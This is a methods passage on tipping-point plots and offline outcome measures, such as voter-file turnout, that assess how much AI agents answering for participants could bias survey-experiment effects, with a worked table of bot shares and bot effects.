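A tipping-point plot shows which combinations of assumptions would overturn a result. TippingPoint, a package for the statistics program R, draws one for trials with missing outcomes. It calculates the effect and its statistical significance for every possible combination of missing outcomes in the two groups, and colors a grid with the results. Readers can see how extreme the missing outcomes would have to be to change the conclusion.

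For bots, one axis could show the bot share and the other the bot effect. The tipping point is the line along which the human effect is zero, which occurs when the bot share times the bot effect equals the measured effect. This table gives some points on that line for the two effects on voting:

| Bot effect | Bot share that explains 21 points | Bot share that explains 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 21% | 1% |
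| 50 points | 42% | 2% |
| 25 points | 84% | 4% |
| 10 points | No share is enough | 10% |

A reader who thinks bots make up less than 10% of the sample and move by no more than 50 points can accept the larger effect without knowing either figure exactly, but can't rule out that bots produced all of the smaller one. Researchers could also use the smallest effect they would care about, such as 5 points, as the threshold instead of zero.

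The plot shows how much a conclusion depends on the assumed bot share and bot effect, but not which values are true. It can mislead if the real problem is something neither axis represents. For instance, the example above assumes equal bot shares in the two groups, but unequal shares can create a false effect even if no bot responds to the treatment. Labeled agents and a verified subsample can help readers decide which part of the plot to believe.

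### Outcomes that need a person

A bot can change an online answer, but it can't attend a town meeting or vote at a polling place. Measuring an offline action tests whether the treatment changed what people do or only the answers submitted through their accounts.

Such an outcome also removes most of the uncertainty about the bot effect. An invented participant never turns up in either group. A real voter who let an agent do the study may still go to the polls, but is about equally likely to do so in both groups because the voter never saw the message. In both cases the bot effect is zero, so bots can shrink the measured effect but not create one. If 10% of participants were bots, a measured rise of 2 points in turnout would mean a rise of 2.2 points among people.

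A study that recruits from voter files, as Velez and colleagues did, could use later files to check whether its participants voted. The researchers would need to match each participant to the right voter, because wrong matches would shrink the estimated effect. They should also look up everyone they assigned to a group, including those who stopped answering surveys, so that dropout can't bias the comparison.

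Some offline records don't require a person's effort. An agent could register an account holder for an event or have a campaign sign delivered, so researchers should count attendance instead of registrations. If a study finds no change in behavior, the messages may still have changed participants' minds.

Turnout is also the wrong measure for many messages. Voter files show whether someone voted but not how, so they could not confirm a change of opinion about basic income. Even when turnout is the right measure, small effects are hard to detect. If 61% of the control group votes, as that study's participants did in 2022, researchers would need about 37,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point increase.
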